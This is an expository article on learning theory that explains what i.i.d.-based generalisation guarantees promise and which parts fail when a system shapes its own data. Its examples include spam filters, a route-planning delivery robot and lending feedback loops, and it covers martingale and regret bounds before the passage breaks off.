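# The i.i.d. assumption in learning theory, and what remains of its guarantees when a system changes its own data

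## What does a learning guarantee promise, and why does it assume i.i.d. samples?

Statistical learning theory studies generalisation, that is, when a rule that fits a sample of data also does well on data outside the sample. Its central results are guarantees, theorems that bound the gap between performance on the sample and performance on new cases. Most of the classical guarantees assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example comes from the same probability distribution and no example affects any other. This assumption suits a passive observer of a stable world much better than a system whose own behaviour changes the data it later receives. What such a system loses depends on what the guarantee promised and where its proof uses the assumption.

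### The setting

In spam filtering, an *example* is a pair (x, y), where x is a message and y is its correct label, spam or legitimate. The examples come from a *distribution* D, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of message and label. D is unknown, and the learner, the procedure that selects a filter, sees only a *sample* of n labelled messages drawn from it. A *hypothesis*, or rule, is a function h that takes a message and returns a label, such as "flag everything that contains the word lottery". The learner has a class H of candidate rules before it sees the sample, and it uses the sample to pick one.

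*Loss* is a number that measures how bad a mistake is. In classification it is usually 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, but the two kinds of error can be given different losses. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026), the textbook that most of this section follows, gives the example of a fire alarm, where a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 kroner and a false alarm costs a 2,000-kroner visit from the fire brigade. Similarly, a spam filter does more harm by hiding a job offer than by letting an advertisement through. The derivation below requires only that losses lie between 0 and 1.

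The *risk* of a rule, R(h), is its expected loss on a message from D. With 0–1 loss, this is the probability that h mislabels the message. The *empirical risk*, R̂(h), is the average loss on the sample, so a filter that mislabels 60 of 2,000 messages has an empirical risk of 3%. Anyone with the sample can compute R̂(h), but the mailbox's owner cares about R(h), which nobody can observe. A learning guarantee concerns the gap between R̂(h) and R(h).

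### Probably approximately correct

Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) gave learning guarantees their now-standard form. Valiant called a class of programs learnable if some algorithm, in polynomially many steps, finds with high probability a program that is almost always right. One adjustable parameter sets both tolerances. At a value of 100, the algorithm must succeed with probability at least 99%, and on success its program may miss at most 1% of the positive cases, weighted by how often they occur. Valiant allowed no false positives, because the classes in the paper did not require them. Valiant remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise, and later writers adopted ε for the error and δ for the chance of failure, along with the name *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. Under a PAC guarantee, the error is within ε of its target with probability at least 1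 − δ. The target is zero if some rule in the class makes no mistakes, which is the case Valiant treated. Otherwise it is the lowest error that any rule in the class attains.

Both hedges are necessary. "Approximately" is needed because a finite sample will usually miss very rare messages. "Probably" is needed because a sample can be very unrepresentative, just as a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, and you can't tell this from the sample alone. The probability 1 − δ applies to the random draw of the sample, not to R(h), which is a fixed number for any given rule.

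Valiant illustrates this with an urn containing a very large number of marbles. If every marble is of a different type, a small sample gives almost no information about the rest. But suppose there are only ten types, in unknown proportions, and we want to see types that together make up at least 99% of the marbles. Valiant's bound shows that 2,921 draws are enough to do this with 99% confidence, whatever the proportions are. Limiting the urn to ten types makes learning possible, just as limiting a filter to a class H does.

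Much of the mathematics already existed in a different line of work. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, started from Bernoulli's theorem, by which the frequency of an event in independent trials approaches its probability as the number of trials grows. They asked when this happens for a whole class of events at once, using the same sample for all of them. For filters, the events are "rule h mislabels the message", one for each h in H. *Uniform convergence* means that the largest gap between R̂(h) and R(h) over all of H shrinks to zero in probability as n grows. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a draft of the results in 1966 and announced them in 1968, well before Valiant, who added the requirement that the computation be feasible.

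Uniform convergence gives a PAC guarantee in two lines. Suppose every rule's empirical risk lies within ε of its risk, and the learner picks the rule ĥ with the lowest empirical risk. Write h* for the rule with the lowest true risk. Then

R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ R̂(h*) + ε ≤ R(h*) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because ĥ did at least as well as h* on the sample. So the chosen filter's error is within 2ε of the best available filter's, and it remains to find how large n must be.

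### One rule: Hoeffding's inequality

Start with a single filter, fixed before anyone looks at the sample. Its losses on the n messages, Z₁ to Zₙ, are then n independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each with expectation R(h), and R̂(h) is their average. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that such an average strays:

P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The proof first bounds the chance that the average exceeds its expectation by ε or more. For a positive number λ, consider the exponential of λ times the total excess, which is the sum of the terms Zᵢ − R(h). The total excess is at least nε exactly when this exponential is at least e^(λnε). By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches a given positive level with probability at most its expectation divided by that level), the chance of this is at most the expectation of the exponential divided by e^(λnε). The exponential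 of the sum is a product of n exponentials, one for each message. Because the messages are independent, the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations, and this step matters for everything that comes later. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8), by a lemma of Hoeffding's for variables confined to an interval of length 1. The chance is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). This bound is smallest when λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same argument covers an average that falls too low, and adding the two bounds gives the factor 2.

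For ε = δ = 0.05, the condition 2e^(−2nε²) ≤ 0.05 holds when n is at least 738. So 738 fresh labelled messages are enough to estimate the error rate of one finished filter to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. This is true whether the filter is a keyword list or a large neural network, provided that nobody used those messages to build or choose it.

### Many rules: the union bound

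Learning violates that proviso. The learner picks the rule that did best on the sample, so the rule depends on the sample, and its losses there are no longer independent draws with expectation R(h). Suppose 1,000 filters each label a sample of ten messages by tossing their own coins. A given filter gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, but the chance that at least one of the thousand does so is about 62%. A learner who picks such a filter gets a rule with an empirical risk of zero and a risk of one half.

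The cure is to ask for more than the learner needs, namely that no rule in the class should have a misleading empirical risk. If this holds, it holds for whichever rule the learner ends up with. The *union bound* is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, and it holds however the events depend on one another. Applied to M rules, each with a failure chance of at most 2e^(−2nε²), it gives

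P(some h in H has |R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2M·e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to at most δ and solving for n yields

n ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²).

With M = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(40,000) ≈ 10.597, the denominator is 0.005, and the quotient is 2,119.3. So 2,120 examples suffice. (Seldin states the theorem for errors in one direction only, where empirical risk understates risk; this drops the factor 2 and brings the number down to 1,981.)

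The quantities in the formula have very different prices:

| Rules M | Tolerance ε | Failure chance δ | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3,501 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 3,041 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 8,478 |

Making the class a thousand times larger requires only 1,381 more messages, because M enters only through its logarithm. Confidence also enters through a logarithm, so raising it takes few extra messages. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many. With 2,120 messages, every filter's estimate is accurate to within five percentage points, so the selected filter may be up to ten points worse than the best of the thousand. Reducing that maximum gap to five points takes the 8,478 messages in the last row.

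The count M must include every rule we could have selected using the sample. Seldin points out that when many research groups try their methods on the same public dataset and publish the winners, the class must include everything that any group tried. If results on the dataset also guided what the groups tried next, a valid bound requires fresh data.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Counting rules doesn't work for a filter with an adjustable cutoff, which computes a spam score for each message and flags all scores above some number a. There are infinitely many cutoffs, so M is infinite and the bound gives no information. But on n messages with different scores, these cutoffs produce only n + 1 different patterns of labels, and two cutoffs with the same pattern have the same empirical risk. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore replaced the number of rules with the *growth function*,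 the largest number of label patterns that the class can produce on n points. They proved that it is either 2ⁿ for every n or bounded by a polynomial in n. The *VC dimension*, named after them, is the size of the largest set of points on which the class can produce every possible labelling. It is 1 for the cutoff filter and d + 1 for a filter that compares a weighted sum of d numerical features with a threshold. When the dimension is finite, the exponential in the bound shrinks faster than the growth function grows, and uniform convergence follows. When the dimension is infinite, the sample may place no constraint on the risk. A class rich enough to memorise the sample contains a rule that flags exactly the spam messages in it and nothing else, which has zero empirical risk but misses all new spam.

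Their bound on the chance of a gap larger than ε is four times the growth function at 2n, times e^(−nε²/8). The exponent is one-sixteenth of Hoeffding's, which increases the number of samples needed. For the cutoff filter with ε = δ = 0.05, this version of the theorem requires about 51,000 messages. Later refinements improve the constants, but very large models have a more basic problem. Seldin warns that the effective amount of selection in a model with billions of parameters can easily be too great for even a very large dataset.

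### Where the assumption enters

The proof uses the i.i.d. assumption in three places. These uses are distinct, because data can violate the assumption in one place and still satisfy it in the others. The union bound and the counting of label patterns don't need the assumption.

Independence makes averages concentrate around their expectations. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses it to replace the expectation of a product with a product of expectations. Seldin stresses that independence matters beyond the proof, since the average of some dependent variables never approaches its expectation. For example, if a faulty mail server draws one message from D and delivers 2,120 copies, the examples are identically distributed, because each copy taken alone has the distribution D. But the empirical risk of any filter on them is either 0 or 1, and a million more copies would not bring it closer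 to the true risk.

When samples share a distribution, their average concentrates near the expectation they have in common. Hoeffding's inequality also covers independent variables with different distributions, but the average then concentrates near the average of their separate expectations. Suppose a filter mislabels 2% of messages from January to June and 10% from July to December, and the sample is spread evenly over the year. The empirical risk will reliably be near 6%, although the filter's error rate was not 6% on any day that year.

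This value is relevant to new cases if they come from the same distribution. The derivation doesn't use future messages. Only the definition of risk connects the result to them, by treating a new message as another draw from D. Spam is a standard case where this is doubtful, because spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters. If they do so the day after training ends, the 2,120 examples still give the estimate of R(h) that the theorem promised, accurate to within five points, but for a distribution that no longer produces the mail.

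Theorists call guarantees of this kind *distribution-free* because they assume nothing about which distribution D generates the data. They still assume that a single, fixed D generates the entire sample and defines the risk. Vapnik and Chervonenkis describe their sufficient conditions as not depending on the properties of the distribution, and Valiant requires an algorithm to succeed for all distributions, with D arbitrary and set by nature. This generality is a strength, since the number 2,120 is the same for a bank's mail as for a university's, and nobody has to assume a bell curve or any other shape for D. But the guarantee does not cover a sequence in which the first message comes from one distribution and the thousandth from another, much less a D that responds to the rule the learner has chosen.

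### When i.i.d. is a fair description

The clearest case of i.i.d. sampling is a random draw from a fixed population. Suppose a company has an archive of ten million labelled messages, and a random number generator picks 2,120 of them, returning each to the pool before the next pick. These examples are i.i.d. by construction, with D the uniform distribution over the archive, so the guarantee applies to the archive without further assumptions about e-mail. The same reasoning applies to an opinion poll with a true random sample. In both cases the sampling procedure makes the examples independent, and the guarantee covers the population sampled. For the company, that means the guarantee does not by itself extend to next year's messages.

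Outside such designs, the i.i.d. assumption is usually a rough model of the world. Daily weather, for example, is not independent. A rainy day makes rain on the next day more likely, so a thousand consecutive days carry less information than a thousand independent ones. Seldin uses the weather as an example of an i.i.d. environment, which is fair as a contrast with spammers, because the weather is uncertain but does not work against the forecaster.

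In practice the company would not return each message to the pool, so the draws would no longer be independent. If an archive held just two messages, one spam and one legitimate, the first draw would determine the second. The draws would still have a weaker property called exchangeability. Examples are *exchangeable* if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. I.i.d. examples are always exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement, since every order of the same messages is equally probable. Hoeffding proved that the same bound, e^(−2nε²) in each direction, still holds for draws without replacement. The dependence even makes the average more accurate, because if the messages drawn so far contain too much spam, the remainder contains too little, and later draws tend to bring the average back toward the archive's true rate.

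Exchangeability alone guarantees less in general. Suppose someone tosses a coin once, out of sight, and connects the filter either to a mailbox with 10% spam or to one with 90%. The messages are exchangeable, and before the toss each has a 50% chance of being spam, but the observed proportion will approach 10% or 90%, depending on the toss, and never 50%. Exchangeability does support comparing examples seen with examples not yet seen in the same sequence, because every ordering is equally likely. Vapnik and Chervonenkis rely on this in the central step of their proof. They imagine a second sample of the same size, permute the 2n messages at random between the two halves, and bound the chance that a rule does much better on one half than on the other. Symmetry under reordering is enough for that step, but they need independence to get from the second half to the true probability.

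The same idea explains why a filter's score on its own training messages overstates its accuracy. If one of those messages had been swapped for a new one, the learner might have chosen a different filter, so training messages and new messages are not exchangeable once the filter has been chosen. Messages held back from training are exchangeable with new ones, as long as both come from the same source. Mail in order of arrival often doesn't meet this condition, because December's spam differs from January's. Shuffling the year's messages before splitting them into a training half and a validation half makes the two halves exchangeable with each other, but not with the following January's messages. Seldin therefore suggests that anyone who wants to gauge variation over time in data such as product reviews should keep the data in order, train on the earlier part and validate on the later part.

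## Which parts of the guarantee fail when a system changes its own data?

A program can learn to predict congestion on a network link from past traffic. If the network then uses the predictions to reroute traffic, the load on the link changes and the predictions no longer hold. Seldin gives this as an example of a feedback loop, in which deploying an algorithm changes its environment and the generalisation guarantees stop applying. The proof remains correct, but it assumes that the examples are independent, that they share one distribution, and that new cases come from it too. A system whose actions affect its data can violate all three assumptions at once.

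### Dependent examples

One of Seldin's exercises is to construct identically distributed variables whose average always differs from their expectation by at least one half. One solution is to toss a fair coin once, write 1 for heads or 0 for tails, and report that result m times. Each report has expectation 0.5, but the reports are identical, like the faulty mail server's copies of one message, so their average is either 0 or 1 and is wrong by exactly 0.5 for every m. If the reports came from 738 independent tosses, Hoeffding's inequality would put the chance of so large an error below about 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

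The proof fails at the step that replaces the expectation of a product with a product of expectations. For independent reports, this step bounds the expected exponential of the total excess by e^(mλ²/8). For m copies of one toss, the total excess is m times a single excess, and Hoeffding's lemma gives only e^(m²λ²/8). The remaining steps then give a bound of e^(−2ε²) in each direction, which does not depend on m and equals the bound for a sample of one.

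Milder dependence slows learning without stopping it. If someone reports each toss ten times, 7,380 reports give only as much information as 738 independent tosses. A delivery robot with a camera has this problem because it takes hundreds of pictures of the same pavement each time it turns into a street. The number of streets it has entered is a better guide to its effective sample size than the number of pictures.

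### A shift in where the system goes

Suppose the robot uses a rule that labels each image of the pavement ahead as passable or blocked. The rule is right everywhere except in a market quarter, where stalls block the pavement but the rule labels every image passable. On the robot's old routes, 1% of images come from the market, so the rule's risk is 1%. The company then lets the robot plan its own routes, and the planner favours pavements that the rule labels passable. The share of images from the market rises to 30%, and so does the rule's risk, although neither the rule nor the market has changed. More images from the old routes would not have revealed this problem, because the rule's true risk on those routes was 1%.

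How far can the risk move? Write P for the old distribution of examples and Q for the new one. The *total variation distance* d_TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. For every rule h whose losses lie between 0 and 1,

|R_Q(h) − R_P(h)| ≤ d_TV(P, Q),

where the subscript names the distribution on which the risk is taken. With 0–1 loss there is almost nothing to prove, because the risk is the probability of the event "h makes a mistake". For a general loss L between 0 and 1, the expectation equals the area under the curve of P(L > t) as t runs from 0 to 1. Therefore

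R_Q(h) − R_P(h) = ∫₀¹ [Q(L > t) − P(L > t)] dt ≤ ∫₀¹ d_TV(P, Q) dt = d_TV(P, Q).

The inequality holds because "L > t" is an event for each t. Exchanging P and Q gives the other direction.

The robot meets this bound exactly. Assume that the new routes change only the share of market images, and that images within the market and outside it keep their old distributions. Then for any event B,

Q(B) − P(B) = 0.29 × [P(B | market) − P(B | elsewhere)].

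The bracket never exceeds 1 in absolute value, and it equals 1 when B is the event "the image comes from the market", so the distance is 0.29. The theorem therefore bounds the risk by 0.01 + 0.29 = 0.30, which is the robot's risk. No general bound that uses only the old risk and the total variation distance can be tighter.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, describes many practical shifts in the same form. It treats the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or world regions, each with a fixed distribution, and lets the proportions differ between training and testing. In one example, a model that classifies land use from satellite images was right on 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. If nine in ten images came from the Americas and the rest from Africa, the same model's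 accuracy would be about 53%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 35%.

The shift adds to the sampling error and does not shrink as the sample grows. It counts twice when a learner selects a rule, because it can raise the selected rule's risk and lower that of the best alternative. If every empirical risk lies within ε of the risk under P, the selected rule's risk under Q is within 2ε + 2d_TV(P, Q) of the best available. Tian (2024) states a bound of this kind in *Lecture 2*, with a separate term for changes in how inputs are labeled. For the thousand rules and 2,120 examples of the earlier calculation, a shift of 0.29 raises the bound on this gap from 0.10 to 0.68.

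### The domain adaptation bound

Total variation distance has two drawbacks, as Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples when the distributions are arbitrary. It also counts differences on events that have no bearing on the mistakes of any rule in the class. Their alternative applies to *domain adaptation*, in which a learner has labelled examples from a source distribution S and wants a rule for a target distribution T. They give the example of a spam filter that learns from the mail of existing users and then serves a new user. For every rule h in the class H, the bound is

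R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ.

R_S(h) is the rule's risk on the source, which the guarantee for i.i.d. samples controls.

The divergence d(S, T) compares the two distributions only on sets of inputs where two rules in H disagree. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that S and T assign to any such set, so half of it never exceeds the total variation distance. Unlike that distance, d(S, T) can be estimated from unlabelled inputs when H has finite VC dimension v. With m inputs from each distribution, the estimate adds a term 4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m] to the bound, which then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For the cutoff filter, where v = 1, reducing this term to 0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 188,000 unlabelled messages from each distribution.

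The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target risk that any single rule in H attains. It is small when one rule works well on both the source and the target, for instance because old and new users mostly agree on what counts as spam.

The proof compares h with h*, the rule that attains λ. R_T(h, h*) is the probability under T that the two rules disagree, and R_S(h, h*) is the same probability under S. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + R_T(h, h*). By the definition of d, R_T(h, h*) exceeds R_S(h, h*) by at most ½·d(S, T). On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so R_S(h, h*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since R_S(h*) + R_T(h*) = λ.

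One way to measure the divergence is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best classifier of the relevant kind has an average error rate of e on the two samples, half the divergence is 1 − 2e. For the robot, the best classifier labels every market image new and every other image old. It is wrong for 1% of the old images and 70% of the new ones, so e is 35.5% and half the divergence is again 0.29, provided that two rules in H disagree on every market image and on no others.

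No such test exists for λ, because it depends on target labels that the learner does not have. The bound therefore needs an assumption linking the two distributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of failure without one. In a version adapted to the cutoff filter, the training messages have odd spam scores and are all legitimate, while the new messages have even scores and are all spam. Odd and even scores alternate, so no range of scores is much more common in one set than in the other, and the divergence is close to zero. Each score also has the same label wherever it occurs, a condition known as *covariate shift*. A filter that learns from the odd scores flags nothing and misses nearly all the new spam.

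A better algorithm would not help. The same training messages and new scores could occur in a second world where all the new messages are legitimate. The learner gets the same data in both worlds, and any filter's error rates in the two worlds add up to 1. So in at least one world, the learner has at least a 50% chance of returning a filter with an error rate of at least 50%, however many labelled source messages and unlabelled target messages it has. The paper also proves that a small λ is not enough if the divergence is large. Assuming that both are small is enough, and covariate shift cannot replace either assumption.

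Methods that adjust the training data face the same obstacle. One method reweights the labelled examples so that their inputs resemble the target's. The impossibility paper gives two cases with the same training data and target inputs but different target labels. Given enough data, reweighting reduces the target error from 100% to near zero in one case and raises it from zero to near 100% in the other. Another method trains a neural network to produce features that look alike in both domains. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which such features and a low source error still do not produce a good rule for the target. Even under strong assumptions, adaptation may require many examples. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* describes settings where the number required grows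 without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, although most of the examples can be unlabelled.

A system that changes its own data also cannot estimate the divergence before the change, because the estimate needs inputs from the target distribution. The robot has no images from its new routes until it has driven them.

### When the distribution depends on the system

The bounds so far compare two given distributions and hold whatever caused the difference. In a feedback setting, the system takes part in determining the second one. Let Fₜ₋₁ be its *history* up to the end of round t − 1, meaning everything it has observed and done. Let πₜ be its *policy* in round t, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. The next example is then a draw

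(xₜ, yₜ) ~ D(Fₜ₋₁, πₜ).

The system chooses πₜ based on Fₜ₋₁, so any draw can influence every later distribution. The i.i.d. setting is the special case where D(F, π) is the same for all histories and policies.

In an *exogenous shift*, the distribution also changes over time, but the system does not cause the change. Two runs of the same world with different policies would produce examples with the same distribution in every round. Under *agent-induced distribution shift*, which some researchers call auto-induced distributional shift, the distributions would differ between the two runs. A hospital that buys a new scanner causes an exogenous shift for a model that reads its scans, whereas the robot's planner causes an agent-induced one. The record of a single run may look the same in both cases, because it does not show what would have happened under another policy.

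Feedback can also turn a shift into dependence. Suppose the robot's first day determines, with equal probability, whether the planner stays on the old routes or switches to the new ones permanently. The average error then tends to either 1% or 30%, never to the 15.5% expected beforehand. The system's decision has the same effect here as the single coin toss in the earlier example.

Selecting a rule also becomes harder. Under an exogenous shift, all candidate rules are used on the same new distribution, so they can be compared by their risk on it. Under feedback, each rule h may produce its own distribution D(h), so its risk in use, R_D(h)(h), depends on h through both its predictions and the data it encounters. Suppose a second rule for the robot errs on 3% of images in every part of town. The first rule errs on only 1% of the old data, so the learner picks it. But the first rule sends the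 robot to the market and the second does not, so their error rates in use are 30% and 3%. The learner picks the worse rule even though uniform convergence holds for both on the old distribution. Research on *performative prediction* studies how a rule's risk depends on the distribution it produces.

A weaker guarantee survives if the system's influence on its data is limited. If no candidate rule moves the distribution more than τ in total variation from the one that produced the sample, the selected rule's risk in use is within 2ε + 2τ of the lowest that any candidate attains. The old sample contains no information about τ, so someone has to establish it from knowledge of the system and its surroundings. τ also has to cover the whole period of use, since 29 updates that each move the distribution by 0.01 can together move it by 0.29.

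### Four routes

Which part of the guarantee fails depends on whether a system changes the inputs, the labels given the inputs, or both. A change in the inputs affects the divergence term of the domain adaptation bound, and we can measure that term with unlabelled data. A change in the labels given the inputs can raise λ, and we need new labels to detect the increase.

| Route | Inputs | Labels given the inputs |
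|---|---|---|
| The system enters different situations | Change | Stay the same if the input records everything relevant |
| The system determines which labels it sees | Change in the labelled sample | Stay the same if the selection used only recorded inputs |
| People respond to the system | Often change | Often change |
| The system's outputs return as training data | Change if the system generates inputs | Change if its outputs replace true labels |

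The robot in the market changes its data through the situations it enters. Its planner changes how often the camera sees stalls, but a pavement full of stalls is blocked on any route. If the new routes also took the robot out after dark, when a black patch is more often a hole than a shadow, similar images would have different labels from before.

A lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases in Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives this example along with hiring, where an employer learns about the skills of the people it hired, and policing, where the police register crime in the neighbourhoods they patrol. The lender's decisions can change which applicants have labels even if the applicants stay the same. If the lender decides from recorded features alone,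 the sample may have a different mix of features, but borrowers with given features repay as often as all applicants with those features would. If a loan officer also relies on an unrecorded impression from an interview, the accepted applicants may be better risks than rejected applicants with the same features, and the sample would then also overstate how often applicants with those features would repay.

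People's responses to a system can change the mix of inputs, the label for the same features, or both. Pagan and colleagues describe non-native speakers who give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, which changes the mix of inputs. They also describe a lender that charges a high-risk borrower more interest and so makes default more likely, which changes the label for the same features. An applicant who opens several credit lines to improve a credit score changes both, because the input is different and the score now predicts repayment less well. Advice based on a prediction has a similar effect. Seldin observes that boxers typically do not wear glasses, so boxing is a good predictor of reasonable eyesight, but taking up boxing does not improve vision. If a clinic prescribed boxing lessons to its short-sighted patients, boxing would no longer be a good predictor of their eyesight.

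When a spam filter's classifications are archived as if they were correct labels, its outputs become training data. The messages stay the same, but each label is now the filter's output. A filter that mislabels 10% of mail therefore has zero empirical risk on this archive, however large the archive grows. A language model trained on its own text changes both the inputs and the labels, because it generated the context as well as the next word it learns to predict.

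Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by the part of the decision process that a decision affects, and they checked their classification against 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions. A decision can affect who comes before the system (a *sampling* loop), what those people are like (an *individual* loop), what the system measures about them (a *feature* loop), the result it tries to predict (an *outcome* loop), or the data that train or validate the model (an *ML model* loop). This divides people's responses more finely than the table does. The ML model loop corresponds to the labels a system reveals. Its general definition covers any decision that modifies the training data, so it could also include a system's own outputs, although the examples concern which real outcomes enter the dataset. A robot that moves through a city fits less easily into a scheme built around individuals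 who arrive for a decision. Pagan and colleagues also point out that retraining alone does not create an ML model loop, because the model does not select its own data if new examples enter the dataset whatever the system decides.

A feedback loop can make a system's data better or worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. In one version, users left if they did not get a recommendation, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The group with less interest in the recommended item fell from 504 users to 89. In another version, the system began by underestimating one group's interest, and clicks on its recommendations provided accurate measurements that removed the error over 50,000 steps. Both results follow from the dynamics the researchers chose, so they show that feedback can have either effect, but not how often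 each occurs in deployed systems.

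## What can be guaranteed with no assumption about how the data arise?

Two kinds of theorem hold even if each example comes from a distribution that depends, in an unknown way, on everything the system has seen and done. Concentration bounds for dependent data limit the difference between the losses the system observed and its expected losses at the time. Regret bounds limit how far its total loss can exceed that of the best fixed rule on the same data. Without further assumptions, neither kind bounds the loss on future data.

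### Averages over a run that the system shaped

The delivery robot labels one image per round. Before round t, the history Fₜ₋₁ and the current policy determine the distribution of the next image, and the current rule hₜ has some expected loss on that distribution. This expected loss is the *conditional risk*, rₜ = E[Zₜ | Fₜ₋₁], where Zₜ is the robot's loss in round t. The conditional risk was 1% on the old routes and is 30% on the new ones.

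The difference Zₜ − rₜ has expectation zero given any history, so these differences form a *martingale difference sequence*. A gambler's winnings from each bet at a fair table are another example. The gambler may choose each stake based on earlier results, so the winnings can depend on one another, but no staking system makes the next bet favourable on average.

This property repairs the step of Hoeffding's proof that failed for dependent examples. The proof needs a bound on the expectation of a product of T exponentials, one per round. Given the history before round T, the first T − 1 factors are known numbers, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expectation of the last factor by e^(λ²/8). Take that factor out, repeat the argument for round T − 1, and continue back to round 1. The bound on the whole product is e^(Tλ²/8), exactly as for independent examples, and the remaining steps give the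 *Azuma–Hoeffding inequality*:

P(|(1/T) Σ (Zₜ − rₜ)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Tε²).

For 10,000 rounds and 95% confidence, ε = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136. At that confidence level, the robot's observed average loss is within about 0.014 of its average conditional risk, even if the robot replaced its rule every day, planned its own routes and influenced every label. For the guarantee to hold, losses must lie between 0 and 1, the robot must fix hₜ before the image arrives, and someone must observe the loss in every round. A lender that never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid does not meet the last condition.

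The average now estimates a different quantity. When someone tosses a coin once and reports the result m times, the first report has conditional expectation 0.5, but every later report has a conditional expectation equal to the result, which is by then in the history. The average of the reports and the average of their conditional expectations differ by only 0.5/m, as the inequality allows, although both are far from 0.5. Similarly, if the first day fixes the robot's routes for good, its record can be used to estimate the risk on those routes.

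The union bound also still holds. For 1,000 rules fixed in advance, each rule's average loss over 10,000 rounds is within about 0.023 of its own average conditional risk, for all the rules at once. But these are risks on the images that the robot actually encountered, and another rule might have taken it down other streets.

### From the rounds played to the next one

If the robot spends 10,000 rounds on its old routes and the planner changes them overnight, the record shows an error rate near 1% and the inequality holds, but the risk in round 10,001 is 30%. Using the record to bound the risk in the next round requires a limit on how far the distribution moves. If it moves by at most vₜ in total variation distance between rounds t and t + 1, then hₜ's risk on the next distribution is within vₜ of rₜ. Averaged over the run, the risk one step ahead is within 0.014 + V/T of the observed loss,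 where V is the sum of the vₜ. Because this bound is on an average, a single move of 0.29 adds only 0.000029 to it, even though the move leaves the robot with a risk of 30% for as long as it stays on the new routes.

Zaichyk (2025), in *Learning under Distributional Drift*, proves a bound with the same structure for systems in a feedback loop. Movement of the distribution is measured in Fisher–Rao distance, which depends on how easily one could use data to tell neighbouring distributions apart. The total movement, C_T, combines exogenous drift with drift in response to the learner's policy. The expected gap between observed performance and performance one step ahead is of order T^(−1/2) + C_T/T, apart from smaller terms. A matching lower bound shows that this rate cannot be improved in general. The theorem assumes that the distributions form a smooth family with finitely many parameters and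 that the system stays within a bounded region of it.

The system's own record may not be enough to determine C_T. Zaichyk also proves that shifts of order C_T/T can be statistically indistinguishable from no shift when only performance is observed. Detecting such drift may therefore require measuring something other than the system's losses. Zaichyk's experiments suggest that well-chosen measurements can detect the drift that matters for risk, including in one test on real data that did not fit the assumed family.

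A separate problem arises when a rule trains on an example and the system then scores it on that same example. Azuma–Hoeffding does not cover this case, because the rule was not fixed beforehand. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, imagine that in each round the environment draws two examples, from a distribution that may depend on the history. A fair coin decides which one the learner receives, and the other exists only in the proof. The more the learner fits its example, the more its loss on a member of the pair reveals about the coin. If Iₜ is the mutual information between that loss and the coin, given the history and the pair, the average gap between loss on the unseen examples and loss on the training examples is at most

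(2/T) Σ √(2Iₜ).

Mutual information is zero when the loss reveals nothing about the coin and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when it reveals the coin completely. If the mutual information is 0.0001 per round, the gap is at most 0.028. If it is ln 2, the bound is 2.35, which is useless for losses between 0 and 1.

In earlier arguments of this kind, all the pairs are drawn at the start. This fails under feedback, because a different early coin flip would have changed the predictions and so the later labels. Futami and Fujisawa assume only that, given the history, swapping the two examples in the current pair leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Their bound applies to online learning, to learners that choose which labels to request, and to choices among actions with unknown rewards. However, the unseen examples in the bound come from the same round as the training examples, so it does not cover data from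 the next distribution either.

### Regret and exponential weights

*Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed rule on the same sequence of data. To make a regret bound hold for every possible source of data, theorists imagine an *adversary* who picks each example after seeing everything the learner has done so far. Such a bound doesn't assume that the data come from a probability distribution.

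Picking the rule with the fewest past mistakes works for i.i.d. data but fails when an adversary chooses the labels. Suppose there are two rules, "always spam" and "always legitimate", and the adversary gives each message the label that contradicts the learner's current choice. The learner is wrong in all T rounds, while the better rule is wrong in at most half of them. The adversary can do this to any learner whose choice it can predict, so the learner has to randomise.

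The *exponential weights* algorithm starts by giving each of N rules a weight of 1. In each round it picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to the rule's weight. It then multiplies each rule's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η is a small positive number. The adversary may know all the weights, but not the current random pick.

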